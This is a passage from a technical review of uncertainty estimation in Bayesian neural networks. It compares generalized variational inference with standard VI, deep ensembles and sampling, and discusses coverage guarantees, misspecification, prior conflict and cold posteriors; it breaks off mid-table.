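This example makes Laplace and DVI look better than they would on real networks, whose posteriors have many peaks. A single normal distribution covers one peak, while an ensemble can reach several.

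Mean-field GVI also shares a limitation with mean-field VI and dropout. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. They proved that in simple cases neither mean-field Gaussian distributions nor Monte Carlo dropout can give substantially more uncertainty between two well-separated regions of low uncertainty than inside them. Someone with data on small and large houses would want wider intervals for medium ones, but these distributions can't always provide them. The proof applies to the distributions, however they are fitted, so changing GVI's divergence does not remove the limitation.

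### Deep ensembles as GVI without a prior

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derived ensembles and Langevin sampling from the GVI objective. They multiply the divergence by a factor $\lambda$ and let $Q$ be any distribution over the network's weights. They run gradient descent on $Q$ rather than on the means and standard deviations of a fixed family, and measure the size of each step by the Wasserstein distance. Because a computer can't store an arbitrary $Q$, they simulate a set of particles, each a complete weight setting, whose distribution changes in the same way.

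The choice of divergence determines how the particles move. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no divergence term, so each particle follows ordinary gradient descent from its own random start, exactly as in a deep ensemble. The KL divergence adds a pull toward the prior and random noise to each particle's motion, which makes the method a Langevin sampler. Adding the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that depends on the similarity of their samples, makes the particles repel one another.

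Without a divergence term, the ensemble's distribution depends on where the networks start. Wild and colleagues prove that each local minimum receives a share of the networks equal to the probability of starting in its basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to it. Suppose the total loss has two equally wide valleys, at $-2$ and $2$, and is 3 lower at $-2$. Under a prior symmetric around zero, the exact posterior puts about 95% of its probability in the valley at $-2$, because $e^3 \approx 20$. If the starting weights follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and the valleys meet at 0, half the networks end up in the valley at $2$.

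Some researchers conclude that a deep ensemble is not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* notes that the inventors of ensembles did not consider them truly Bayesian either, but that later researchers reinterpreted them that way. The argument for this is that a prediction only requires the average over weights, and a few networks in different high-probability regions may estimate that average better than many draws from around one peak. The disagreement is partly about the word "Bayesian", since both sides accept that ensembles don't converge to the posterior.

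Given unlimited time, the Langevin version converges to the posterior. The repulsive version converges to the minimizer of its own objective if it also has unlimited particles. In practice, these guarantees did not lead to better scores. On eight UCI regression data sets, the plain and Langevin ensembles each had the best NLL on three, and the repulsive ensemble on two. Wild and colleagues explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 local minima. They ran 20 particles from the same 20 starting points under each method, and 16 of them ended up alone in a minimum. Noise and repulsion only moved each of these particles around within its minimum, so all three methods gave nearly the same result.

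Their scores also suggest that the predictive distributions were poor. On the power-plant data, the best of the three had an NLL of 13.7. A calibrated normal forecast with constant standard deviation $s$ has an expected NLL of $\log s + 1.42$, so it would need an $s$ of about 215,000 megawatts to score 13.7, and the plant produces less than 500. Standard VI scored about 2.8 on the same data in the experiment described next. The ensemble comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method gives usable intervals.

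### The founding experiment

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas compared GVI with standard VI and DVI by changing only the objective in existing DVI software. The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, with a normal prior and a mean-field normal $q$. They trained it for 500 epochs using Adam with default settings and batches of 32. The main results cover five UCI data sets: Boston housing, concrete strength, energy use, power-plant output and yacht resistance. For each, they drew 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data, and averaged RMSE and NLL over the splits.

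GVI used the Rényi divergence with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. DVI used the Rényi divergence with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 and the ordinary alpha-divergence with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 and 0.

| Method | Weight posterior, compared with VI | Predictive distribution, compared with VI | Scores, compared with VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVI, $\alpha = 0.5$ | wider | wider | worse RMSE and NLL |
| GVI, $\alpha > 1$ | narrower | narrower | better RMSE and NLL, until $\alpha$ becomes too large |
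| DVI | wider | generally much narrower | NLL often better, RMSE much less so |

GVI with $\alpha = 0.5$ was the worst setting overall and the only GVI setting with a wider weight posterior than standard VI. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 improved both scores, but the gains flattened and then reversed as $\alpha$ grew. Narrower weight posteriors therefore gave better predictions up to a point. This is a problem for the usual argument for changing the divergence, which is that VI's weight posterior is too narrow.

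The researchers argue that the default prior is poor and that a larger $\alpha$ lets the network ignore more of it. Their theory also suggests a simpler description, that a larger $\alpha$ acts much like repeating the data. For $\alpha > 1$, the Rényi penalty is never less than $1/\alpha$ times the KL penalty, and it behaves similarly to that scaled KL penalty when the posterior is narrow. Scaling the KL penalty by $1/\alpha$ gives the same posterior as counting every observation $\alpha$ times. In the one-weight example, GVI at $\alpha = 2$ gives a posterior variance of 0.049, and standard Bayes with each observation counted twice gives 0.048.

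The BNN experiment included no run with a down-weighted KL divergence, so it can't show whether the Rényi divergence matters or whether any weaker penalty would work as well. The experiments on deep Gaussian processes, which stack several Gaussian processes in layers, did include that comparison. With three layers and the usual loss, down-weighting KL improved both scores on all three data sets, and up-weighting it made them worse. Using the Rényi divergence in the last layer generally had little effect or hurt performance.

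The size of the effect varied by data set. On the power data, the plotted RMSE values are all about 4.0 to 4.1, so the methods hardly differ. On the yacht data, they range from roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Each observation appears in about five of the 50 test sets, so the splits overlap heavily and the standard errors in the plots are probably too small.

The benchmark applied earlier to GFSVI, a normal forecast with constant variance equal to the mean squared error, also gives a rough check of interval widths here. An RMSE of 4.05 on the power data implies an NLL of 2.82, close to the plotted values. The Boston, concrete and energy results also agree with the benchmark. On the yacht data, an RMSE of 1.0 implies an NLL of 1.42, while the plotted values are about 1.7 to 1.9. A constant width either about 40% too small or about twice the right size would explain a gap of that size. The check can't distinguish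 between the methods, and it concerns average width rather than coverage.

### Why DVI's predictions came out narrower

GVI at $\alpha = 0.5$ and DVI both widened the weight posterior, but only GVI's predictive distribution became wider as a result. Knoblauch and colleagues traced the difference to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by plotting the spread of the network's output separately from the full predictive distribution for four Boston test houses. DVI's output spread was wide, as expected, but training had made $\sigma^2$ so small that it more than cancelled the extra spread.

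They blame the way DVI learns $\sigma^2$. DVI looks for the $q$ closest to the exact posterior, which itself depends on $\sigma^2$. Optimizing $\sigma^2$ at the same time changes the posterior being approximated, and can favor a noise level that makes it easy to approximate over one that describes the data. In GVI, $\sigma^2$ appears only in the loss, so optimizing it means choosing the best-fitting loss.

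A second explanation is less damaging to DVI. In GVI and VI, as shown earlier, the learned $\sigma^2$ already includes the output spread, so the prediction includes the spread twice. With $\alpha = 0$ and plenty of data, the form of DVI that Hernández-Lobato and colleagues introduced in 2016 instead approximately scores each observation by the averaged prediction. The best $\sigma^2$ is then roughly the squared error minus the spread.

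Suppose that training errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the output spread is 0.3 under VI and 0.36 under DVI.

| | Learned $\sigma^2$ | Total variance | 95% prediction interval | Coverage if new errors have SD 0.4 | Coverage if new errors have SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI | 0.25 | 0.34 | ±1.14 | 99.6% | 98% |
| DVI, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.03 | 0.16 | ±0.78 | 95% | 88% |

In this example, as in the experiment, DVI has the wider weight posterior, a tiny noise variance and the narrower interval. Its interval is the right width if new errors resemble training errors, and too narrow if the network has overfitted. The real scores are consistent with this, because DVI often improved NLL without improving RMSE much, which suggests better predictive widths. Small noise variances therefore do not prove overconfidence, but they do show that the width of the weight posterior is a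 poor guide to the width of a prediction interval unless one also knows how the method set the noise.

### More data sets and robust losses

Three further data sets did not fit this pattern. On kin8nm, which concerns a simulated robot arm, GVI with $\alpha > 1$ did at least as well as standard VI, but DVI clearly beat both. The best version had $\alpha = 0$, which favors covering the whole posterior. On the naval data, from a simulated ship's engine, this tendency of DVI was very harmful. On the wine-quality data, the best GVI setting was close to $\alpha = 1$, which is standard VI, and the differences were within the margin of error. Choosing $\alpha = 2$ by default would have helped on the five main data sets but not on all the others.

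A second set of experiments on the Boston, concrete, energy and yacht data replaced the log-likelihood with the robust beta and gamma losses, both with their parameter at 1.01, and combined each with either KL or the Rényi divergence at $\alpha = 0.5$. A robust loss with KL gave the best RMSE on all four data sets, ahead of standard VI and every version of DVI. The NLL results were mixed, but the Rényi divergence helped on two data sets, despite having been the worst choice with the log-likelihood. So the effect of a divergence depends on the loss, even though GVI's theory treats them as separate choices.

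### Comparisons with dropout, sampling and ensembles

The original GVI experiment did not include dropout, Langevin sampling or ensembles. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning with Generalised Variational Inference* (2022), Felekis, Damoulas and Paige compared GVI with all three and with standard VI, using real and synthetic data and a wider set of network designs. They concluded that GVI has "attractive properties" in uncertainty quantification, robustness to the prior and predictive performance, especially for BNNs. This conclusion is favorable, but it doesn't mean that GVI beat every other method on every measure. Damoulas is also one of GVI's inventors.

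In a larger test, *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, including Damoulas and Knoblauch, 2022) compared nine approximate Bayesian methods with an ordinary network at detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The nine methods were dropout, mean-field VI, GVI, "radial" BNNs (a variant of VI with a differently shaped weight distribution), ensembles of each of these, and deep ensembles.

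They trained each method on EyePACS, a public American data set, and separately on images from a hospital district in central Finland. They tested on both, and on public sets from India (APTOS, 3,662 images) and France (Messidor-2, 1,744 images). The networks had to decide whether a patient needed referral and to assign one of five severity grades. The referral decisions were scored by AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. The grades were scored by weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the graders, penalizes large disagreements more, and reaches 100 for perfect agreement.

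To test the uncertainty estimates, they ranked the images by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is highest when the network is least sure. They then removed the most uncertain 30% or 50%, as if referring them to a doctor, and scored the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, the scores should rise. The table shows results for networks tested on the data source they were trained on, first for all images and then for the more certain half.

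| Method | Referral decision, EyePACS (AUC) | Five grades, EyePACS (kappa) | Five grades, Finnish hospital (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0 → 97.4 | 79.7 → 81.3 | 81.0 → 70.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7 → 98.4 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 80.3 → 72.1 |
| Mean-field VI | 94.8 → 97.6 | 78.4 → 79.0 | 79.9 → 81.4 |
| GVI | 94.9 → 98.2 | 79.0 → 86.9 | 80.0 → 74.8 |
| Radial BNN | 94.8 → 97.8 | 80.2 → 87.9 | 79.9 → 77.6 |
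| Deep ensemble | 95.8 → 97.9 | 81.3 → 86.4 | 81.1 → 78.4 |
| GVI ensemble | 95.5 → 97.9 | 80.7 → 84.6 | 80.9 → 66.6 |

GVI does best against standard VI on the five-grade EyePACS task. Their scores are almost equal before uncertain images are removed, but removing them raises GVI's score by 7.9 points and VI's by 0.6. On the Finnish data, removal raises VI's score slightly and lowers GVI's by 5.2 points. Without removal, deep ensembles have the best five-grade scores on both data sets.

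GVI's uncertainty was also unreliable on images from another country. When networks trained on EyePACS were tested on the Indian images, removing the half with the most uncertain predictions lowered every method's AUC. GVI's fell the most, from 95.2 to 82.3, while the ordinary network's fell from 95.5 to 88.8. On the French images, removing the most uncertain half raised every method's AUC. A GVI ensemble trained on the Finnish data reached 100.0 there, but an ensemble of mean-field VI networks did almost as well, at 99.9.

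The choice of uncertainty measure mattered more than the choice of method. Jaskari and colleagues replaced entropy with an estimate of the expected loss in kappa, which accounts for how far apart the possible grades are. On the Finnish data, the methods' scores for the more certain half ranged from 66.6 to 81.4 with entropy and from 87.3 to 89.9 with the new measure. The GVI ensemble scored highest, at 89.9, but the ordinary network scored 89.4. The new measure made results worse on the Indian and French images.

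These results provide little evidence about calibration. Removing uncertain images tests only how the network ranks images by uncertainty, so doubling every entropy would not change the scores. The margins of error come from resampling the test images, so they leave out variation between training runs. The task is classification, so it also produces no prediction intervals for a continuous outcome.

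In *Federated Generalised Variational Inference*, Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2025) applied GVI to federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sharing their data. Their method, FedGVI, extends partitioned VI, which represents the shared posterior as a product with one factor per client. To update, a client divides its own factor out of the posterior, uses the resulting "cavity distribution" as a prior for its own data, and sends back the revised factor. FedGVI allows robust losses and other divergences in this step.

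GVI with a Rényi divergence is not coherent, so splitting the data can change the posterior. *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* analyses whether repeated rounds of updating converge to a fixed point, and proves robustness to a wrong likelihood. The paper describes the resulting uncertainty as calibrated, but robustness doesn't imply that the predictive intervals have the right coverage.

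### Where sampling and ensembles do better

HMC is the better choice when the user wants the exact posterior and has enough computing power, so researchers use it to judge the other methods. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) compared several kinds of ensemble with published HMC results for the same network. Ensembles whose members also used dropout-style randomness came closer to HMC than plain ensembles did. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, found that on a small example an ensemble beat simple VI because its members landed on different peaks of the posterior. The ensemble's predicted mean and standard deviation still differed clearly from those of a sampler.

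Agreement with HMC is a fair test of VI, DVI and Laplace because they approximate the exact posterior, but not of GVI with a different divergence, which has a different target. The two kinds of method can be compared only by their predictions on new data, and the evidence from those comparisons is conflicting for ensembles.

According to Wild and colleagues, deep ensembles typically beat methods such as standard VI. The earlier retinopathy studies that Jaskari and colleagues review found broadly similar results. In one, a single radial BNN beat dropout and mean-field VI but not a deep ensemble, and an ensemble of radial BNNs beat all of these. In another, an ensemble of dropout networks did best on images like the training data, and an ensemble of mean-field VI networks did best on images from elsewhere.

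Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner reached the opposite conclusion in *Neural Network Ensembles and Variational Inference Revisited*, finding that VI on its own outperformed ensembles. They argue that the earlier comparison was confounded because it changed the model and the inference method at the same time. For example, if the ensemble's networks predict a separate noise variance for each input while the VI network assumes a constant one, the ensemble's better NLL may come from its noise model. A fair comparison of GVI with ensembles would give both the same network and noise model, and score accuracy and interval width separately.

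Tomczak and colleagues found that ensembles of VI networks improved on single ones. Ensembling GVI networks had mixed results in the retinopathy study. On EyePACS, it raised the five-grade score from 79.0 to 80.7 on all images but lowered it from 86.9 to 84.6 on the half with more certain predictions.

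## Does any theory guarantee the stated coverage?

No known theorem guarantees that the predictive intervals of a GVI network contain new observations at the stated rate. Bayesian theory guarantees this for the exact posterior, but only if the prior and the likelihood are correct. GVI theory shows that the posterior concentrates on the right weights with unlimited data, but this doesn't determine the width of the intervals. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any posterior by correcting the intervals on held-out data.

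### What a Bayesian interval promises

Suppose that nature draws the true weights from the prior and then draws the data from the likelihood. Given any particular data set, the true weights then follow exactly the posterior distribution, so a 95% credible interval contains the quantity it describes with 95% probability. Since this holds for every data set, it also holds on average over all of them:

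$$P_{w\sim p,\;\mathcal{D}\sim p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)}\big(w \in C(\mathcal{D})\big) = 0.95.$$

The same argument applies to prediction intervals. *Approximate posterior calibration* describes how analysts use this property to check their software. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from each, and count how often the intervals contain the parameter that generated the data. Intervals from an approximate posterior, such as a variational one, generally fail this check.

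The average is over weights drawn from the prior, but a user's data come from one true process. The table shows the difference in the one-weight example, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and ten observations of noise variance 1. It gives the coverage of the exact 95% Bayesian intervals over repeated data sets, for several fixed values of the true weight.

| True weight | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of the prediction interval |
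|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
| 5 | 68% | 93% |
| 10 | 13% | 86% |

The prior pulls the posterior mean towards zero by one eleventh of the true weight, but the interval keeps the same width, so it loses coverage when the true weight is large. Weights beyond 3 in either direction have a prior probability of only 0.3%, so these failures hardly affect the average coverage. The prediction interval loses coverage more slowly because it also includes the noise.

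More data weaken the prior's influence. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameter values as the data grow, and credible intervals come to match confidence intervals. Melev and Kauermann (2025) argue in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* that machine learning rarely has enough data for this, since models often have far more parameters than observations. Even the small housing network has more weights than training observations.

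GVI with a Rényi divergence loses the prior-averaged coverage guarantee even when the prior and likelihood are correct. In the one-weight example, its credible intervals contained more probability than stated at $\alpha = 0.5$ and less at $\alpha = 2$.

### The consistency theorem for GVI

Knoblauch (2019), in *Frequentist Consistency of Generalized Variational Inference*, proved that GVI posteriors collapse onto a single point as data accumulate. The point is the parameter value with the lowest expected loss in the population. Dividing the GVI objective by the number of observations shows why:

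$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w)\Big] + \frac{1}{n}\,D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term approaches the expected population loss, while the second vanishes as $n$ grows. The limiting objective is smallest when $q$ puts all its probability on the best parameter value. The proof must show that the minimizers converge as well as the objective. It covers mean-field normal families when the observations are independent and the prior's tails are at least as heavy as a normal distribution's. It also allows the model to be wrong, in which case the posterior collapses onto the least bad parameter value.

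Knoblauch's simulations agree with the theorem. In a regression with 20 coefficients, the posteriors converged under all the divergences he tried, though at different speeds. The reverse KL divergence, which swaps the prior and the posterior in the formula, left more uncertainty than the usual KL. The choice of loss, however, affected which values the posteriors converged to. When he corrupted about 5% of the observations in a mixture model, the log-likelihood led to the wrong values under every divergence, while a robust gamma loss still led to the true ones.

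A posterior can collapse onto the right value and still give intervals that are too narrow at every sample size. In the one-weight example with a true weight of 0, the 95% credible intervals have these half-widths and coverages:

| Observations | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ (Bayes) | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.75, 99% | ±0.59, 96% | ±0.43, 85% |
| 100 | ±0.27, 99% | ±0.20, 95% | ±0.14, 84% |
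| 10,000 | ±0.028, 99% | ±0.020, 95% | ±0.014, 83% |

All three posteriors shrink to a point at 0, consistent with the theorem. But for large $n$, the posterior variance is close to $1/(\alpha n)$, while the mean of the observations has variance $1/n$ across data sets. So at $\alpha = 2$ the interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, no matter how much data there is.

The table uses the 2022 paper's version of the Rényi divergence, which has an extra factor of $1/\alpha$. Knoblauch's consistency paper leaves this factor out. The variance then approaches $1/n$ for every $\alpha$, so the credible intervals reach 95% coverage. This fits his finding that the Rényi posteriors converged at practically the same speed as standard VI.

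The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and even a rate would not guarantee the stated coverage. *Early-stopped aggregation* (Ohn, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves near-optimal rates for variational Bayes with general losses, but such rates hold only up to a constant factor. In the table above, a constant factor makes the difference between 83% and 95% coverage.

Neural networks also violate one of the theorem's conditions, that a single parameter value has the lowest expected loss. Renumbering the 50 hidden units of the housing network gives more than $10^{64}$ weight settings that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged. A posterior that concentrated on these equivalent settings would still give one function, but the theorem does not prove that the posterior concentrates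 there.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, give a reason for doubt even when inference is exact. They restricted the inner-layer weights to a finite list of candidates, which makes the exact predictive distribution a computable mixture of normal distributions. They then built candidates that fit the training data equally well and found that some made different predictions at new inputs. When the input dimension, network width and number of observations grew in proportion, the predictive variance did not shrink, and for a given shape of network it increased. They conclude that the full Bayesian predictive distribution may be poorly calibrated. However, they did not measure coverage, and because they used random inputs and chose the candidates by design, the result shows only what can happen in a large network.

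### Error from the approximation

Even with a true model and plenty of data, a restricted family $\mathcal{Q}$ can make credible intervals too narrow. *Inadequacy of interval estimates corresponding to variational Bayesian approximations* (Wang and Titterington, 2005) established this for mixture models, which describe data as coming from several hidden groups. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (Hjort and Titterington, 2026; text from 2010) describes the same tendency of variational posteriors to underestimate variance.

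A simulation in *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows why mean-field intervals can have low coverage. With three groups and 500 observations, the 95% intervals for the group means had a length of 0.303 however far apart the groups were. They would have this length if each group held a third of the data and every observation's group were known. When the groups are far apart, observations are easy to assign to groups and coverage approaches 95%. When the groups overlap, the assignments are uncertain, but the intervals leave out that uncertainty and cover too little. In the topic models of *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models* (2018), which describe documents as blends of themes, 90% mean-field intervals covered between 61% and 89% of the true values, depending on the amount of data and the strength of the signal.

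Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, worked out the large-sample behaviour in general. The mean-field posterior becomes normal around the right value, but its variances stay too small. In the earlier example of two parameters with a correlation of 0.9, the consequences for 95% credible intervals are as follows, if the exact posterior is itself calibrated:

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Coverage |
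|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1 | 0.19 | 61% |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% |
| $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99% |

*CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) reports that, in regression with many coefficients, the exact 95% intervals kept their coverage under a correct prior. The mean-field intervals covered more or less than the exact ones, depending on the sign of one parameter of the problem.

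For neural networks, the sharpest result concerns the gaps between clusters of data, where, as described earlier, mean-field networks with one hidden layer can't show much extra uncertainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this as a bound on the variance of the output. Let $p$ and $q$ be two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and let $r$ be a point between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

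$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

The proof first holds the weights of the hidden layer fixed. Because the output weights are independent, the variance of the output is then the sum of each hidden unit's squared activation times the variance of its output weight, plus the variance of the offset. Each squared activation is a convex function of the input, so the sum can't have a hump in the middle. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that allow a hump. The randomness of the hidden layer contributes a second part of the variance, and the proof gives a similar bound for it.

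Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The bound allows the output a standard deviation of at most 0.14 at the origin, so the 95% prediction interval there is at most $\pm 0.34$. If the output's standard deviation there should be 1, this interval contains only 26% of new observations. Overall coverage would not reveal this failure if few test points lie between the clusters.

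Exact inference did not show the same problem when Foong and colleagues tested it on a small two-dimensional data set with two clusters. HMC and a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide network both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than near them. Mean-field VI gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than at the data.

The bound does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that mean-field distributions over the weights of these networks can approximate any continuous predictive mean and variance functions as closely as one likes. A good distribution therefore exists, but training may not find it. In their experiments with deeper networks, standard VI often produced the same overconfidence in the gap. GVI with another divergence would select a different member of the family, but no theorem guarantees that it would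 be better.

In *Bend to Mend*, Liu and Li (2025) give what they call the first coverage guarantee for variational Bayes. The guarantee holds in the limit of large samples, after a recalibration that adjusts the weight of the likelihood. It concerns a chosen parameter rather than a new observation. They tested the method on mixture models.

### Error from a wrong model

If the likelihood is wrong, the exact posterior can have the wrong width as well. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, illustrate this with the mean of a normal distribution. The true variance of the observations is $\psi^2$, but the analyst assumes $\sigma^2$. With a flat prior and a factor $\eta$ that multiplies the loss, the 95% credible interval is

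$$\bar{y} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\eta\, n}}.$$

The interval shrinks to the true mean for every $\eta$, so the posterior is always consistent. But the interval has 95% coverage only if $\eta = \sigma^2/\psi^2$, where $\sigma$ is the assumed standard deviation and $\psi$ is the true one. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\psi = 2$, the ordinary choice $\eta = 1$ gives 67% coverage at every sample size.

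For a single parameter, let $J$ be the average curvature of the loss at its minimum and $K$ the variance of its slope there across observations. In large samples, the posterior variance is $1/(\eta n J)$, while the best-fitting value varies across repeated data sets with variance $K/(nJ^2)$. The two agree if $\eta = J/K$. The log-likelihood of a true model has $J = K$, so Bayes' rule needs no adjustment. When $J$ and $K$ differ, an adjustment is needed because the posterior variance does not depend on $K$.

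The problem occurs with dependent data even when the noise level is right. If a file contains every observation four times, the curvature of the total loss is four times what it should be. A 95% credible interval is then half as wide as it should be and covers the true value 67% of the time.

In GVI, both the loss and the divergence affect this comparison. The robust beta loss at $\beta = 1.1$ with noise variance 1 has $J/K = 1.25$ even when the model is true, so with the KL divergence the 95% credible intervals have about 97% coverage. In large samples, the Rényi $\alpha$ acts like $\eta$, so $\alpha > 1$ gives correct credible intervals only if the posterior would otherwise be too wide, for example because the model overstates the noise.

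Syring and Martin choose $\eta$ by resampling. They draw new data sets from the observed one, construct a credible interval from each, and adjust $\eta$ until 95% of the intervals contain the value that best fits the original data. In a simulated quantile regression, which estimates how a quantile of the outcome depends on an input, their intervals had 95% coverage at sample sizes from 100 to 1,600. With 100 observations, they were also shorter than those of the competing methods. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that three other ways of choosing $\eta$ are not designed to achieve a stated coverage, and that Syring and Martin's method requires computing many posteriors.

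With several parameters, $J$ and $K$ become matrices, and a single number $\eta$ can't reconcile them unless they are proportional. Syring and Martin show this for a model that treats correlated pairs of observations as independent. They needed a drastic adjustment, $\eta = 0.015$, and the adjusted posterior matched the full posterior for the mean but was somewhat too wide for the variance.

*Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (Tamano and Tomo, 2025) also corrects the shape, by multiplying the posterior draws by a matrix estimated from $J$ and $K$. Tamano and Tomo prove that the resulting regions have the right coverage in large samples for any choice of $\eta$. Their theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, a best parameter value with no equally good values nearby, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction. ReLU networks fail the last two conditions, because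 a hidden unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the loss.

Even when these corrections work, they calibrate intervals for the best parameter value within the wrong model. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, a calibrated 95% interval contains the best straight line 95% of the time but may miss the curve almost everywhere. Wang and Blei show in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that the standard VI posterior also centres on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth in KL divergence.

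### A prior in conflict with the data

Melev and Kauermann tested how a badly placed prior affects prediction intervals. They simulated a linear regression with 20 coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, 30 training observations and noise of variance 4. The model was correctly specified, with the noise variance known. They varied only the prior mean of the coefficients, from −10 to 10, and kept the prior variance at 2. They computed nominal 90% prediction intervals and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

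Observed coverage fell to about 50% as the prior mean moved away from 0. With 30 observations and 20 coefficients, there was too little data to outweigh the prior, so the predictions became less accurate. The intervals stayed the same width, because in linear regression with known noise the posterior variance does not depend on the outcomes.

They also report that the intervals covered less than 90% at every prior, including the one centred at 0. The shortfall at 0 is probably a numerical artefact, because they approximated the intervals by sampling instead of using the exact formulas. A prior centred at 0 with variance 2 is wider than the distribution that generated the coefficients, so exact intervals should cover slightly more than 90%. The large drop in coverage for distant priors, however, follows from the exact formulas.

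Melev and Kauermann adopt Knoblauch and colleagues' view of Bayes' rule as an optimization problem. The objective rewards fit to the data and closeness to the prior, but it does not include coverage. They therefore propose treating a posterior as a weighted ensemble of models and judging it by how often its intervals contain the true value.

A Bayesian can reply that the 90% intervals are only guaranteed 90% coverage when the true coefficients are drawn from the prior, and that the experiment violates this condition. A prior with mean 10 and variance 2 expresses near certainty that the coefficients lie between 7 and 13, but the true ones were about seven prior standard deviations from the mean. The argument also holds under the optimization view, because minimizing loss plus KL divergence over all distributions gives exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian would also compare the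 prior's predictions with the data before using it, which would make the conflict obvious here.

A coverage guarantee that assumes the prior is right is useful only to someone who believes the prior, and people who train neural networks rarely do. Foong and colleagues calculate that independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ priors on a network with four hidden layers of 50 units give its output a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, where about 1 would suit normalized data. GVI starts from the premise that such priors are wrong, so its users can't rely on this guarantee.

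For priors over functions, *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2022) analyses the coverage of variational Gaussian processes when one fixed function generates the data. Coverage is good if the posterior variance exceeds the squared bias of the posterior mean and bad if the squared bias is larger. The same is true of the exact posterior. A kernel much smoother than the true function causes this kind of bias, because the mean smooths away real variation and the variance does not increase to account for it.

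### Tempered and cold posteriors

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power, and a cold posterior raises the prior to the same power as well. With $U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \log p(w)$ as before, the cold posterior's density is proportional to $e^{-U(w)/T}$ for a temperature $T$ below 1. If the original posterior is normal, cooling multiplies its variance by $T$ and leaves its mean unchanged.

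Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that cooling the posterior improved the predictions of image and text classifiers, and that the uncooled Bayes posterior often predicted worse than an ordinary trained network. This was awkward for Bayesian deep learning, because a correct model with a correct prior should need no cooling.

One explanation is that the likelihood overstates the noise. People who assemble image data sets tend to leave out ambiguous pictures, so the labels are more reliable than the model assumes. In the normal example, when the assumed variance is larger than the true one, the required $\eta = \sigma^2/\psi^2$ is above 1, which makes the posterior sharper. Melev and Kauermann instead cite Grünwald's work on wrong models, known as safe Bayes, but its usual remedy is to give the data less weight.

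Data augmentation may account for much of the benefit of cooling the posterior. Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image adds information, but the usual likelihood counts all the copies as one observation. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on image networks in 2021 and found little evidence that cooling helped once they removed augmentation.

The prior may also be a cause, because one that favours implausible functions may leave the posterior too wide. The results of Fisher and Marzouk are compatible with this. If weight settings that fit the training data equally well give different predictions for new inputs, a distribution concentrated on fewer of them can predict better, though it understates the posterior's uncertainty.

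Better predictions do not imply better coverage. If the uncooled posterior had the right width, halving the temperature to $T = 1/2$ would lower the coverage of 95% credible intervals to 83%. In the earlier example with an output spread of 0.3 and noise of 0.4, coverage of the 95% prediction interval would fall to 92%. If the uncooled posterior was too wide, cooling could improve calibration instead. Wenzel and colleagues found better cross-entropy, the classification version of NLL, but higher accuracy also improves that score.

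The same ambiguity surrounds GVI with $\alpha$ above 1, which narrowed the weight posterior and improved RMSE and NLL in the founding experiment. With plenty of data, $\alpha = 2$ has the same effect on the variance as $T = 1/2$. The two differ when the prior conflicts with the data. In the one-weight example with ten observations averaging 10, the 95% credible intervals are:

| Method | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
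|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 9.09 | 8.50 to 9.68 |
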